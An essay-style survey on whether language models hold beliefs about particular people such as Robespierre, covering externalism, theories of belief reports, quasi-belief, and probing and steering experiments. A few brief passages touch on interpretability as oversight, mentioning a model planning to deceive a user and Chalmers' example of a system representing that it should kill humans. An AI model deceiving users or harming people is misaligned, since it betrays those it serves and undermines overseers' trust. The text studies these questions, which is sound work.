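Lewis's remedy is a principle of charity, on which an interpreter should attribute attitudes that would be reasonable for someone "who has lived the life that he has lived". Part of this principle is the preference for natural properties, which doesn't depend on the past. But what a thinker can reasonably believe about Robespierre depends on the evidence it has had, and the duplicate has had none. The closest thing its trained twin has to a life is its training, which included a great deal of writing about the French Revolution. If training counts as a life, charity supports the ordinary interpretation of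 the twin but gives no similar reason to interpret the duplicate that way.

An interpreter might treat the duplicate's weights as though they were memories. It would then be reasonable for the duplicate to believe that someone called "Robespierre" died in 1794. However, this would not settle whether the belief is about Robespierre or a counterpart on a copy of Earth, because both men fit the apparent memories.

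*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, raises a similar problem for current AI systems. Drawing on W. V. Quine and Davidson, it argues that several incompatible sets of attitudes may explain an AI agent's behaviour and internal organisation equally well, even if the interpreter assumes that the agent is ideally rational. In that case, an interpretationist has no unique set of beliefs to discover. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism about these systems or defend much stricter constraints on interpretation.

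This conclusion is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on how different the rival interpretations are. Lewis accepts that reference is often slightly indeterminate, and gives the example of "mass" in Newton's physics, which later turned out to fit two different quantities about equally well. An interpretation on which a chatbot believes that Robespierre escaped is a much more serious rival. The abstract also mentions only constraints from rationality or behaviour, not history, which Davidson relied on in the Swampman case.

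### Reading attitudes off a mechanism

The problem has practical consequences for what Chalmers calls propositional interpretability, a research programme that aims to work out an AI system's attitudes from its internal mechanisms and behaviour. Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. It also matters whether the system treats something as a goal or as a fact. He proposes a "thought logging" system that would list another system's attitudes as they change. An entry might read "Judge (credence 0.98): Robespierre was executed in 1794", where credence is degree of belief.

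Externalism is a difficulty for this project because it implies that two systems could have the same internal states but different beliefs. Chalmers offers three ways to deal with it.

One option is to give the interpreter facts about the system's environment as well as its mechanism. Chalmers already includes a neural network's history, along with its weights and activations, among the computational facts an interpreter could use. An interpreter with this information could write different entries for the duplicate and its trained twin. But Chalmers warns that it may be hard to say in advance which environmental facts are relevant, and that some of them may be unknown. For a large model, the relevant facts might include which documents developers trained it on and whom the writers of those documents were talking about.

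An interpreter could instead record only narrow content, the part of a thought's content, if there is one, that depends only on what is inside the thinker. The interpreter could then write the same entry for the duplicate and its twin. Chalmers believes that every mental state has narrow content, in addition to "wide" content that depends on the environment.

He also suggests a compromise: the interpreter could use environmental facts where they are available and descriptions elsewhere. For example, "the clear liquid around here" could replace "water" without much loss. A similar entry for Robespierre might be "the revolutionary called 'Robespierre' who dominated the Committee of Public Safety". But this description still names the committee. A fully narrow entry would have to replace that name with another description, and would soon become very long.

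### What narrow content could tell us

Narrow content would be enough to predict much of what a model outputs, such as its suspicion of a letter that Robespierre supposedly wrote in 1799. It is also useful for safety, because a plan to deceive a user has much the same structure whoever the user is.

But an interpreter could not tell from narrow content alone who or what a belief is about. Lewis gives the example of Fred and Ted, who have each heard of a pretty town called "Castlemaine". They might be exactly alike in the psychological states that explain what they do, but they have heard of different towns, and only Fred believes that Castlemaine in Victoria is pretty. Similarly, if two users describe different neighbours called Lu to a chatbot in exactly the same words, its states could be identical in the two conversations, and a narrow log would contain the same entries. If one Lu holds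 office hours and the other has retired, the belief that Lu holds office hours would be true in one conversation and false in the other, but the log would not show which.

Some people who think meaning depends on what is inside the thinker deny that language models have it. Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science*, hold that a causal connection to the world is neither necessary nor sufficient for cognition. On their view, an agent must instead treat its sensory states as coming from outside and try to explain them. They think a brain in a vat could do this, but that language models don't, because they don't treat text as something that people wrote in order to communicate. If they are right, the duplicate and its twin both lack thoughts for the same internal reason. But Grzankowski and colleagues' reply to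 Bender applies here too, since a model might learn to represent what writers think and want by predicting words.

### Descriptive belief at most

Structure alone cannot give the duplicate a singular belief about Robespierre. It also cannot give the duplicate a descriptive belief about whoever dominated the Committee of Public Safety, because the permutation argument applies to "dominated" as much as to "Robespierre". The duplicate could have descriptive beliefs if its states play the role of beliefs and something like Lewis's preference for natural properties gives its general words their ordinary meanings. A sufficiently detailed description might then happen to fit Robespierre.

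A variation on Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt shows why this isn't the same as having a singular belief about Robespierre. Suppose historians discover that he was only a figurehead, and that Saint-Just secretly wrote his speeches, made his decisions and did nearly everything else that the books say Robespierre did. The trained model's beliefs, if it has any, would still be about Robespierre, and many of them would turn out to be false. The duplicate's beliefs would be about whoever best fitted its description. Saint-Just would fit it best in everything but the name, so the duplicate's beliefs would be about him and largely true.

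Semantic instrumentalists allow that the duplicate could get a singular belief by naming whoever fits its description. Even if they are right, that belief would be about Saint-Just.

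## What does a report of a model's belief say, and when is it true?

Even if the duplicate has no belief about Robespierre in particular, someone who reads its output might say "The duplicate believes that Robespierre was executed", and most listeners would probably accept the report. Whether the report is true depends partly on the duplicate and partly on what people use belief reports to say. Examples from older philosophical debates about belief reports suggest that a true report can reveal little about the believer.

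### Ralph and Ortcutt

W. V. Quine introduced the standard example in 1956. Ralph has several times seen a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and believes that this man is a spy. Ralph also slightly knows a respected, grey-haired man in the community, whom he once saw at the beach, and is sure that this man is not a spy. He doesn't realise that they are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Does Ralph believe that Ortcutt is a spy?

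Read *de re*, the question is only about whom Ralph's belief concerns. Read *de dicto*, it is also about how Ralph thinks of him, which philosophers call the guise of the thought. Let B(*r*, *g*, F) mean that *r*, thinking of something under the guise *g*, believes that it is F. Let Of(*g*, *x*, *r*) mean that *g* is one of *r*'s ways of thinking of *x*. Then we can write the two kinds of report like this:

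*De dicto*: B(Ralph, the man in the brown hat, spy)

*De re*: ∃*g* (Of(*g*, Ortcutt, Ralph) ∧ B(Ralph, *g*, spy))

The *de re* formula is still true if we replace "spy" with "not a spy", because Ralph also thinks of Ortcutt as the man at the beach, who he believes isn't a spy. So Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy and also that he isn't. This doesn't make Ralph illogical, because he holds the two beliefs under different guises.

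The coined-name case is similar. If a model has a belief about Robespierre when it writes that Marion Starlight was executed, then the report "The model believes that Robespierre was executed" is true of that belief on the *de re* reading. The report is false of it on the *de dicto* reading, because the model holds the belief under the guise "Marion Starlight".

A *de re* report is therefore only as clear as the relation Of. David Kaplan showed in the 1960s that Of must require more than a fitting description. Suppose Ralph believes that there are spies and that no two of them are exactly the same height. He can conclude from this alone that the shortest spy is a spy. Suppose also that the shortest spy is a woman named Vera. If a fitting description were enough, Ralph would believe of Vera that she is a spy, even though he has no information about her that would interest the security services.

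Philosophers call the step from a *de dicto* report to a *de re* one exportation. Kaplan allowed it only if the guise stands for the person, comes from the person causally, as a photograph does, and is vivid, meaning that it plays a major part in how the believer pictures the world. "The shortest spy" fails the causal condition. A trained model's "Robespierre" plausibly meets it, through the training text, and may also be vivid if the model connects the name with a lot of information. The name of a minor deputy who appears twice in the training text might not be vivid enough. The duplicate fails the causal condition, however much information it has.

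#### Pierre and London

Saul Kripke's 1979 puzzle about belief concerns a man, Pierre, who uses two names for one city. Pierre at first speaks only French, and from what he has heard about London he concludes "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to a shabby part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without anyone translating for him. He comes to say "London is not pretty", but he still accepts the French sentence because he doesn't realise that London is Londres.

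Kripke derives a contradiction in Pierre's beliefs from two everyday principles. The first, disquotation, is that a competent speaker who sincerely accepts a sentence after reflection believes what it expresses. The second is that a correct translation of a true sentence is also true. Together they imply that Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that London is not pretty. Yet Pierre could not discover a mistake by logic alone, because he is missing a fact about geography. Kripke offers no solution and concludes that our ordinary practice of reporting beliefs breaks down in such cases.

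People apply something like disquotation to chatbots when they see the answer "1794" and report a belief. This is risky because it isn't clear that a chatbot's answers are sincere or that it has reflected on them. A chatbot could also resemble Pierre. Suppose it answers "1794" in French and "1793" in English, however users word the question. By Kripke's principles, it believes both. If it has separate stores of information about Robespierre in the two languages, we can describe it as we describe Pierre, by saying which guise goes with which date. If its answers vary at random, there may be no belief to report.

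### From true reports to cheap singular thoughts

A *de re* report appears to attribute to someone a belief about a particular thing. John Hawthorne and David Manley use such reports to argue that singular thought requires no acquaintance with its object. Openshaw sets out their argument with a story about the Queen, who wants to award a medal to a spy. Her assistant, M, rolls a die to choose a continent, gets Asia, and looks up the top-performing spy posted there, Bond. M tells the Queen only that a spy has been selected. At the secret ceremony, which the Queen does not attend, M says, "The Queen believes that Bond is a hero."

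1. M's report is true.
2. A true report that uses a name for something requires the believer to believe a singular content about that thing, that is, a content that partly consists of the thing itself.
3. Believing a singular content is enough for having a singular thought.
4. So the Queen has a singular thought about Bond.
5. But the Queen is not acquainted with Bond in any obvious sense.
6. So singular thought does not require acquaintance.

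Mental files may not be necessary either. Schwarz, in *On revisionist reporting*, uses an example from Ernest Sosa. Army generals decide that the shortest man should go first, and a sergeant tells a soldier called Shorty, "They want you to go first." The generals need not be acquainted with Shorty, and they probably have no mental file on him.

If this argument works, language models can easily have singular beliefs. One true report such as "The duplicate believes that Robespierre was executed" would be enough to show that the duplicate has a singular belief about Robespierre, even though it has no history with him.

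But the argument also makes it too easy for people to have singular beliefs. In another of Openshaw's examples, Alice, who has never heard of any particular philosopher, writes in a blog post that all philosophers are engaged in a worthless enterprise. Phyllis, a philosopher, reads it and says "Alice believes that I am engaged in a worthless enterprise." Her report seems true. If it shows that Alice has a singular thought about Phyllis, then Alice has one about every philosopher, and little remains of the difference between singular and descriptive belief. Openshaw concludes in his thesis, *Singular Representation* (2018), that we cannot use true reports to draw this distinction without collapsing it.

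#### Openshaw's reply

Openshaw accepts that the reports about the Queen and Alice are true, but he denies that believing a singular content is always enough for a singular thought. He thinks "believes" expresses different relations in different conversations, some of them very undemanding. When philosophers discuss what a singular thought is, they use "believes" more strictly. So singular thought can require acquaintance even though many ordinary reports are true without it.

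His theory is about how the words in a report match the representations in the believer's mind. Ann hears rustling in her garden at night and suspects that her neighbour Casey is damaging her vegetables. The culprit is her cat, Bruce, but she thinks Bruce is following her. Her grandchildren, who can see what is happening, can truly say "Ann believes that Bruce is Casey." Two neighbours who don't know about the noise can truly say "Ann believes that Bruce is trailing behind her." It doesn't follow that Ann believes Casey is trailing behind her, because the grandchildren use "Bruce" to match Ann's representation of whatever is in the bushes, while the neighbours use it to match her ordinary representation of her cat.

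In the case of Bond, the representation that matches his name doesn't refer to him at all. Openshaw pairs each part of a content with the word or mental representation that expresses it:

M's report: ⟨Bond, "Bond"⟩, ⟨being a hero, "is a hero"⟩

The Queen's belief: ⟨the *x* such that F*x*, R₁⟩, ⟨being a hero, R₂⟩

Here F stands for being the spy her assistants chose, and R₁ and R₂ are representations in the Queen's mind. At the ceremony, "Bond" can match R₁ because Bond is the only person who fits F. It would not match R₁ in a conversation where it mattered whether the Queen could pick him out. Openshaw defends this loose matching with an everyday example. If Lisa judges that a picture frame is roughly 30 centimetres long, people can usually say that she thinks it is roughly 12 inches long, though these are different properties.

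Openshaw says that a conversation always restricts which matches count, so not just anything can match anything. He thinks we have no reason to believe that any conversation would let someone who thinks his table is brown count as believing that his pen is blue. He also wants a report of knowledge never to be true when the thing supposedly known is false. His treatment of Bond meets this requirement because Bond is the chosen spy, so the Queen's general belief is true if Bond is a hero.

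Openshaw's theory also covers machines. He uses Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program. People may say the program believes it should get its queen out early, because it tends to play that way. Openshaw allows that such a report can be appropriate even if some of the report's words correspond to no representation in the program. So a report that a language model believes something about Robespierre could be true in an ordinary conversation even if the model has nothing like a representation of him.

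Openshaw's argument shows only that loose reporting is compatible with an acquaintance requirement on singular thought, not that there is such a requirement. He acknowledges that if reports aren't a reliable guide to singular thought, philosophers lose much of the evidence they used to decide what singular thought is, and they need some other account of why the notion matters.

### Judging similarity

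In a 1983 book, Stephen Stich gave a different account of why belief reports are so flexible. On his account, a speaker who says "S believes that *p*" is saying roughly that S is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead the speaker to say "*p*" sincerely. Two states can be similar because they have similar causes and effects, occur alongside similar beliefs, or are about the same things. The conversation determines how much each kind of similarity matters.

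His best-known example is Mrs T, who as a young woman was deeply shocked by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901. In old age she gradually lost her memory. When asked what had happened to McKinley, she still replied that he was assassinated, but she could not say whether he was dead or what an assassination is. Most people are reluctant to say that she believed McKinley was assassinated, because she had lost nearly all of the beliefs that normally go with that answer.

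A program that could complete "Robespierre was" with "executed" but could say nothing else about him would have even less related information than Mrs T. Current chatbots have much more. If a user asks whether Robespierre attended Napoleon's coronation in 1804, a chatbot will usually say that he had been dead for ten years. In this respect its state is similar to a historian's. The duplicate's state is just as similar to the historian's in its effects and related information, but the duplicate lacks the historian's connection to Robespierre. On Stich's view, a belief report about the duplicate could therefore be true when a speaker only wants to predict its answers, and false when she wants to know whom it has information about.

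Stich concluded that ordinary belief reports depend too much on the reporter to belong in a science of the mind. If he is right, there may be no further fact about whether the duplicate really has a belief about Robespierre. Openshaw disagrees, because he thinks a singular thought is the same thing whoever reports it. Someone can accept Stich's description of how people talk but reject his conclusion, since science often needs a stricter notion than everyday speech.

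### Adding what the believer doesn't know

Speakers sometimes use a belief report to say what a person would think if she had certain information. Blumberg and Lederman (2020), in *Revisionist reporting*, describe Pete, an expert on teaching tennis who believes that every six-year-old can learn to play in ten lessons. Jane wants the father of her six-year-old niece, Ann, to pay for lessons, so she tells him, "Pete believes Ann can learn to play tennis in ten lessons." The report sounds fine, although Pete has never heard of Ann.

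Blumberg and Lederman think Jane's report is true because Ann's age, together with what Pete believes, implies that Ann can learn. They write "believe\*" for the mental state that philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists study. Pete has no beliefs\* about Ann, but speakers who use the ordinary word "believe" can revise his beliefs\* with the answer to a question that matters in the conversation, here whether Ann is six.

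In their notation, a proposition is the set of possible worlds where it is true. Let Q(*w*) be the true answer to the question at world *w*, and let Rev(Q(*w*)) be the set of worlds compatible with S's beliefs\* after we revise them with that answer. Then, if *p* is the proposition that "P" expresses,

"S believes that P" is true at *w* if and only if Rev(Q(*w*)) ⊆ *p*.

If the answer is consistent with what S already believes\*, revising those beliefs\* means keeping only the worlds where the answer is also true. In every world compatible with Pete's beliefs\*, all six-year-olds can learn to play in ten lessons. Ann is six in every world where the answer is true. So Ann can learn to play in ten lessons in every remaining world, and the report is true.

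A report can be true even if the speakers are wrong about the facts that make it true. Suppose Ann's father and Jane wrongly think that Ann is five and that Pete's view is about five-year-olds. Blumberg and Lederman judge that Jane's report is still true, because Ann is six. A true report can also conflict with what the person believes\*. Suppose Pete has met Ann and wrongly thinks she is five, and he thinks that only six-year-olds can learn in ten lessons. Jane can still truly say that Pete believes Ann can learn, if he would change his mind on finding out her age. Blumberg and Lederman's official theory implies that it would then be false, in the same conversation, to say that he believes she can't, even though he believes\* that she can't.

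There is a limit on what speakers can add. Jane can't say "Pete believes Ann is a six-year-old", although this also follows once we revise Pete's beliefs\* with Ann's age. Blumberg and Lederman propose that the believer's own state must contribute something to the report. They treat a report that breaks this rule as inappropriate rather than false. The rule makes sense if, as they suggest, such reports are shorthand for how someone is disposed to respond to information, because a report that only repeats the speaker's information doesn't describe that disposition.

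The theory also explains exportation. Blumberg and Lederman discuss another of Sosa's cases, in which a prominent citizen they call Fiery secretly starts fires and the public knows the culprit only as the Metropolis Pyromaniac. A collaborator can congratulate Fiery's wife by saying "Everyone knows that Fiery laid last night's fire." Later that day, she can reassure their son that no one knows this. Both remarks can be true, because only the collaborator's conversation adds the information that Fiery is the pyromaniac.

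The theory's main weakness is that Blumberg and Lederman don't say in general which questions a conversation makes available, so it may count too many reports as true. This could be a serious problem. In an earlier paper, *Ultra-liberal attitude reports*, Blumberg and Holguín (2018) argue that if reports like Jane's are true, plausible principles about belief imply that people can know everything about what exists without investigating. Even so, Blumberg and Lederman have good evidence that speakers report beliefs in something like the way the theory describes. They conclude, much as Openshaw does, that philosophers who want to understand singular thought should study what people believe\*, not every belief that others correctly attribute to them.

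Reports about machines are often of this kind. Before Lucie applies for a mortgage, a bank clerk who has seen how SmartCredit scores people with large debts might say "SmartCredit thinks Lucie is high risk." SmartCredit has never received any data about Lucie, so it can't have a singular belief about her. If it believes\* that everyone with debts like hers is high risk, the clerk's report is still true. But the theory doesn't show that SmartCredit believes\* anything, because it only explains how a speaker can revise beliefs\* that a system already has.

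### What "believes" might mean for a model

People disagree about whether to take reports of a language model's beliefs literally. Grzankowski and colleagues call those who think at least some such reports are warranted "inflationists", and those who think they are all misplaced "deflationists". Taken literally, a report is true only if the model has the belief it reports. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs.

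Murray Shanahan takes a more gradual view. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says it is natural to speak loosely of a conversational agent's beliefs, but he urges caution because we can't ask a simple text-based agent whether the pot is full of water. The need for caution lessens as developers add images, web searches and the ability to run code, because we normally use "belief" to explain creatures that find things out by interacting with the world. This is sensible advice about the word, but it doesn't help much with beliefs about Robespierre, because nobody can now learn about him by observing him.

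#### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" to discuss models without settling whether they have beliefs. A system quasi-believes that *p* if we can interpret its behaviour, using an appropriate scheme, as the behaviour of something that believes that *p*. Interpretationists use this condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define quasi-belief. A deflationist can therefore agree that a chatbot quasi-believes that Robespierre was executed, and can use this to predict the chatbot's answers.

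He also argues that quasi-beliefs belong to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. If so, "the model believes that Robespierre was executed" is a loose way to say that most conversations with the model would produce an entity that quasi-believes he was. In the coined-name case, only the conversation in which the model invented "Marion Starlight" produces an entity with a quasi-belief under that name.

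In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that even ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person it is talking to. Yet Congdon says the difference between ELIZA and a language model feels like more than one of degree. Chalmers could reply that an appropriate scheme would exclude ELIZA. But if it did so because ELIZA only looks up stock replies, quasi-belief would depend on internal mechanisms as well as behaviour. Congdon also thinks we must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. This is fair, but we can still use the term in the meantime.

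Another objection is that models behave too erratically to have even quasi-beliefs. Chalmers replies that a consistent core is enough for interpretation to work, and that models lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where they are inconsistent. People may also start to misread "quasi-belief" as "not a real belief". Chalmers doesn't intend this, and in a May 2026 talk he described models as "at least" quasi-agents.

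Calling a state a quasi-belief does not determine whom it is about, because the duplicate's behaviour fits a belief about Robespierre's counterpart on a copy of Earth as well as it fits one about Robespierre. An interpretation scheme would distinguish the duplicate from its trained twin if it took account of history, but not if it used only behaviour. So the disagreement about history becomes a disagreement about which scheme is appropriate.

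#### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that people who talk to chatbots are usually playing a game of make-believe. He builds on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is an object whose real features determine what the players should imagine. A doll prompts children to imagine a baby, and a chatbot's output is likewise a prop that prompts users to imagine that someone has spoken to them. So "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false but true in the game. Listeners can still ignore the pretence and learn when the film is on.

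Mallory's examples concern what chatbots say, but his account extends easily to what they believe. According to *Chatbot apologies* (2025), users who treat a chatbot's output as an assertion are already imagining an agent with beliefs and intentions. On Mallory's account, extended this way, "The model believes that Robespierre was executed" is literally false but true within the game of make-believe.

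The make-believe can be about the real Robespierre. Mallory points out that *A Tale of Two Cities* is about the actual Paris, not an imaginary city of the same name. A prop doesn't need any particular history, since an actor playing Brutus can use a banana as the dagger. Users could therefore play the same game with the duplicate, and it would be true in the game that the duplicate has a belief about Robespierre.

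An obvious objection is that most users don't feel they are pretending. Mallory answers that the alternative, that they are deluded, fits their behaviour badly. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA, thought his secretary was deluded when she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. But if she had believed she was talking to a new kind of person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. *Chatbot apologies* adds that people can pretend without thinking about it, as when someone tells a friend to look at Orion's belt without thinking about the fiction of a hunter in the sky.

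Mallory's argument is stronger against people who say that users are confused than against people who think that models have beliefs, because he assumes that current chatbots lack intentions and rarely have anything like beliefs. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) starts from a similar comparison and reaches the opposite conclusion. It describes two people playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, who sustain their characters by modelling each other's minds, and argues that such characters have many features of real minds if interpretationism is true. Conversations with chatbots might then produce characters that have beliefs. In that case, the belief about Robespierre would belong to the character, not the model.

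#### Dispositions

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe something is to have, for the most part, the dispositions that people associate with believing it. Someone who believes that Robespierre was executed in 1794 is disposed to say so, to conclude that he did not die in his sleep, and to feel surprised by a letter he supposedly wrote in 1799. A belief report summarises these dispositions. If a person has only some of them, Schwitzgebel thinks that saying she has the belief may be neither quite right nor quite wrong, and that it is better to describe the dispositions themselves.

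This account suits language models well. A chatbot may say that Robespierre was executed and draw the right conclusions from it, but contradict itself when a user rewords the question. Whether it can feel surprise depends on whether it is conscious, which makes it harder to say how closely it matches a believer. Schwitzgebel thinks that if only behaviour matters, models may soon have beliefs or may already have them, and that the question becomes more complicated if consciousness matters too.

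But the duplicate has the same tendencies to produce words as the trained model, including the tendency to output "Robespierre was executed". If we describe this as a tendency to say *of Robespierre* that he was executed, we have already assumed that the duplicate's words refer to him. A dispositional account needs something more to determine whom a belief is about.

### One report in three cases

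In the text case, the report "The model believes that Robespierre was executed" is easy to defend once we accept that the model has beliefs. The model uses Robespierre's ordinary name, so the report can be true on both readings. Human writing provides the causal connection that Kaplan required.

In the coined-name case, suppose a speaker bases the report only on the passage about Marion Starlight. If the model had settled on Robespierre when it invented the name, the report is true on the *de re* reading. If it had not settled on anyone, the question "Who is Marion Starlight?" has no true answer, so Blumberg and Lederman's speakers have nothing to add to the model's beliefs\*.

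The table gives the results for the *de re* reading, with the duplicate at its first output. It is based on the assumptions that the model in the coined-name case had settled on Robespierre and, except in the rows on quasi-belief and make-believe, that all three systems have at least some general beliefs.

| Account of the report | Text case | Coined-name case | Duplicate case |
|---|---|---|---|
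| Literal, with Kaplan's conditions | True, if the guise is vivid | True, if the new guise is vivid | False |
| Literal, with no acquaintance requirement | True | True | True, if some description it has fits only Robespierre |
| Openshaw | True in most conversations | True where the model's choice of name doesn't matter | True in some loose conversations, but it has no singular belief if that requires acquaintance |
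| Stich | True | True where the model's choice of name doesn't matter | True if only its answers matter, false if its connection to Robespierre matters |
| Blumberg and Lederman | True | True | True, if adding information to its general beliefs\* implies it |
| Quasi-belief | True | True | Depends on whether the interpretation scheme includes history |
| Mallory | Literally false, true in the game | Literally false, true in the game | Literally false, true in the game |
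| Schwitzgebel | True if it has enough of the dispositions | True if it has enough of the dispositions | Depends on how we describe the dispositions |

Blumberg and Lederman's entry for the duplicate is the most surprising. Suppose the duplicate believes\* that whichever revolutionary leader people call "Robespierre" was executed. This descriptive belief requires the duplicate's general words to have their ordinary meanings. Speakers who know whom people call "Robespierre" can combine that information with the duplicate's belief, and together they imply that Robespierre was executed. The speakers' report that the duplicate believes Robespierre was executed would then be true, just as Jane's report about Pete is true, although the duplicate would no more have a singular belief about Robespierre than Pete has one about Ann.

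Mallory's row is the same in every case, but users would have different reasons to rely on what they learn from the game. He thinks a chatbot can inform people about the world because of how its developers made it and what data they used. The duplicate came about by chance, so a user who knew this would have no reason to trust its date for Robespierre's execution until she had checked many of its other answers.

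## What evidence would show what a model's beliefs are about?

A trained model and its chance duplicate would answer every question in the same way, and researchers who looked inside them would find the same numbers. So no experiment on the two systems could show which of them got its information about Robespierre from historians. Let E be any result that an experimenter could get by questioning a system or inspecting its weights and activations. E is equally likely whichever of the two she is testing, so it leaves the odds unchanged:

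P(trained | E) / P(duplicate | E) = P(trained) / P(duplicate)

We can safely assume that a real chatbot isn't a chance duplicate. A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 112 billion bits, and the chance that random bits would match all of them is 1 in 2 to the power of 112 billion. But this confidence comes from knowing how networks get their weights, since the experiment itself doesn't detect a history.

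The same limit applies in more realistic cases. Suppose a nineteenth-century forger invented a minor deputy, Anselme Tivolet, and later historians believed the forgery. A model trained on their books would have the same inner states and give the same answers as if Tivolet had existed and the books had been accurate. Someone would have to check the archives to find out whether there is anyone for the model's belief to be about.

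Experiments can still show a good deal if we ask separately whether a model has a belief, whether the belief is organised around one thing, and which thing that is.

| What someone might want to show | What would be evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The model believes something | Inner states that track truth and affect the output, and answers that fit together |
| The belief is organised around one thing | The model combines facts it learned under two names for one person, and keeps namesakes apart |
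| That thing is Robespierre | Records of the training text, and the history behind that text |

Training records bear on the last row because they show where a model's information came from. In the case of the two Nora Pellings, a list of the training documents could reveal that 70 of the merged file's 100 items came from the architect, which no measurement of the file itself would reveal. But a list shows only what went in, and some documents may have had almost no effect on the weights. Developers could check by retraining the model without the architect's documents and seeing which answers changed, though this would be very expensive for a large model.

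### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Economists sometimes find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts. Suppose a woman's credence in a claim is *p* and she announces the number *x*. We pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. Her expected payment is

*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*x* − *p*)²,

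which is highest when *x* = *p*. So if she wants money, she should announce what she really believes.

This doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the payment and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give this as one reason to look for beliefs inside models. They argue that researchers get only limited evidence about a model from its behaviour, but can read and change every number in the network.

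The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that receives a model's activations but not the text that produced them. Researchers run the model on many sentences that they have labelled true or false, and train the probe to recover the labels from the activations. A simple probe computes

P(true) = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*),

where **x** is the list of activations, **w** and *b* are numbers learned from the labelled examples, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For illustration, suppose that **x** has only two entries, **w** = (2, −1) and *b* = 0. If "Robespierre was executed in 1794" produces the activations (1.5, 1), the probe computes σ(2), or about 0.88. If "Robespierre was executed in 1804" produces (0.5, 2), it computes σ(−1), or about 0.27. In one real case, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes, a probe reading the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B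 told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about truth, but the model might not use it. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model runs. Adding (1.5, 0) to the activations for the false sentence above gives (2, 2), which raises the probe's answer to 0.88. That rise follows from the probe's formula, so the test is whether the model then writes as if Robespierre had died in 1804.

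Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for calling an inner state belief-like. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four. They trained linear probes on the main list of activations, which each layer adds to, and on the outputs of single attention heads, which move information from one token to another.

| Criterion | What it requires | What Mendozza and Søgaard found |
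|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where we would expect the model to be right | Strong sensitivity to truth in large models |
| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together logically | Moderate in all the models |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | Consistent directions across subjects, if the probe's training data are diverse |
| Use | It helps to produce the output | Steering along the probe's direction reliably changes behaviour |

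Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single heads particularly encouraging. They conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal functionalism, which holds that a belief is whatever plays a belief's role.

Other studies raise doubts about the results on accuracy and uniformity. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) point out that "true" and "widely believed by experts" apply to nearly the same sentences in a typical dataset, so a probe trained to detect the first may be detecting the second. They also cite an early probe that worked on plain statements but failed on their negations, whereas a representation of truth should work for both. Later probes do better on this kind of test. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained only on simple statements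 also work on logically transformed ones and on question answering, though consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models. But *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that these directions are reliable mainly when a model recalls facts, and fail when judging a statement requires intermediate results. The directions also depend heavily on the layer, since early layers seem to encode superficial features of the text.

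These limits are not too damaging here, because "Robespierre was executed in 1794" calls for recall. The larger difficulty is that a truth probe scores a whole sentence. It might give high scores to both "Robespierre was executed" and "The man who dominated the Committee of Public Safety was executed" without showing whether the model connects the two. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately set questions of reference aside, so showing that a state meets all four of their criteria may not establish whom it is about.

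### Names that a model recognises

Some experiments look at how models process names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large stock. For each direction they calculated

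*s* = *f*(known) − *f*(unknown),

where *f* is the fraction of names on which the direction is active. A direction that was active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85.

Some directions were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, regardless of the type of entity. For example, one of the known-name directions responded to "Michael Jordan", and one of the unknown-name directions responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two directions distinguished the film "12 Angry Men" from the invented "20 Angry Men". The directions that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers, and the team found similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B.

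Steering showed that these directions affect what a model does. When the team strengthened the "unknown" direction in the smaller Gemma model, it refused to answer almost every question, even about a famous player. When they strengthened the "known" direction, it made up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. These interventions were about twice the size of the model's ordinary activations, so they may have put the model in states it never reaches by itself. Removing the "unknown" direction from the weights made the model refuse much less often, which is better evidence because removal doesn't push the model into unusual states.

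The team also found part of the mechanism. Attention heads early in the network gather a name into its last token. Later heads move facts from that token to the place where the model produces its answer, and the "unknown" direction weakens this later step. The last token therefore works a little like the label on a mental file. The familiarity signal is much less specific, because LeBron James and San Francisco produce the same one. It resembles a person's feeling of having heard a name before. Sherlock Holmes, who never existed, would presumably produce it too.

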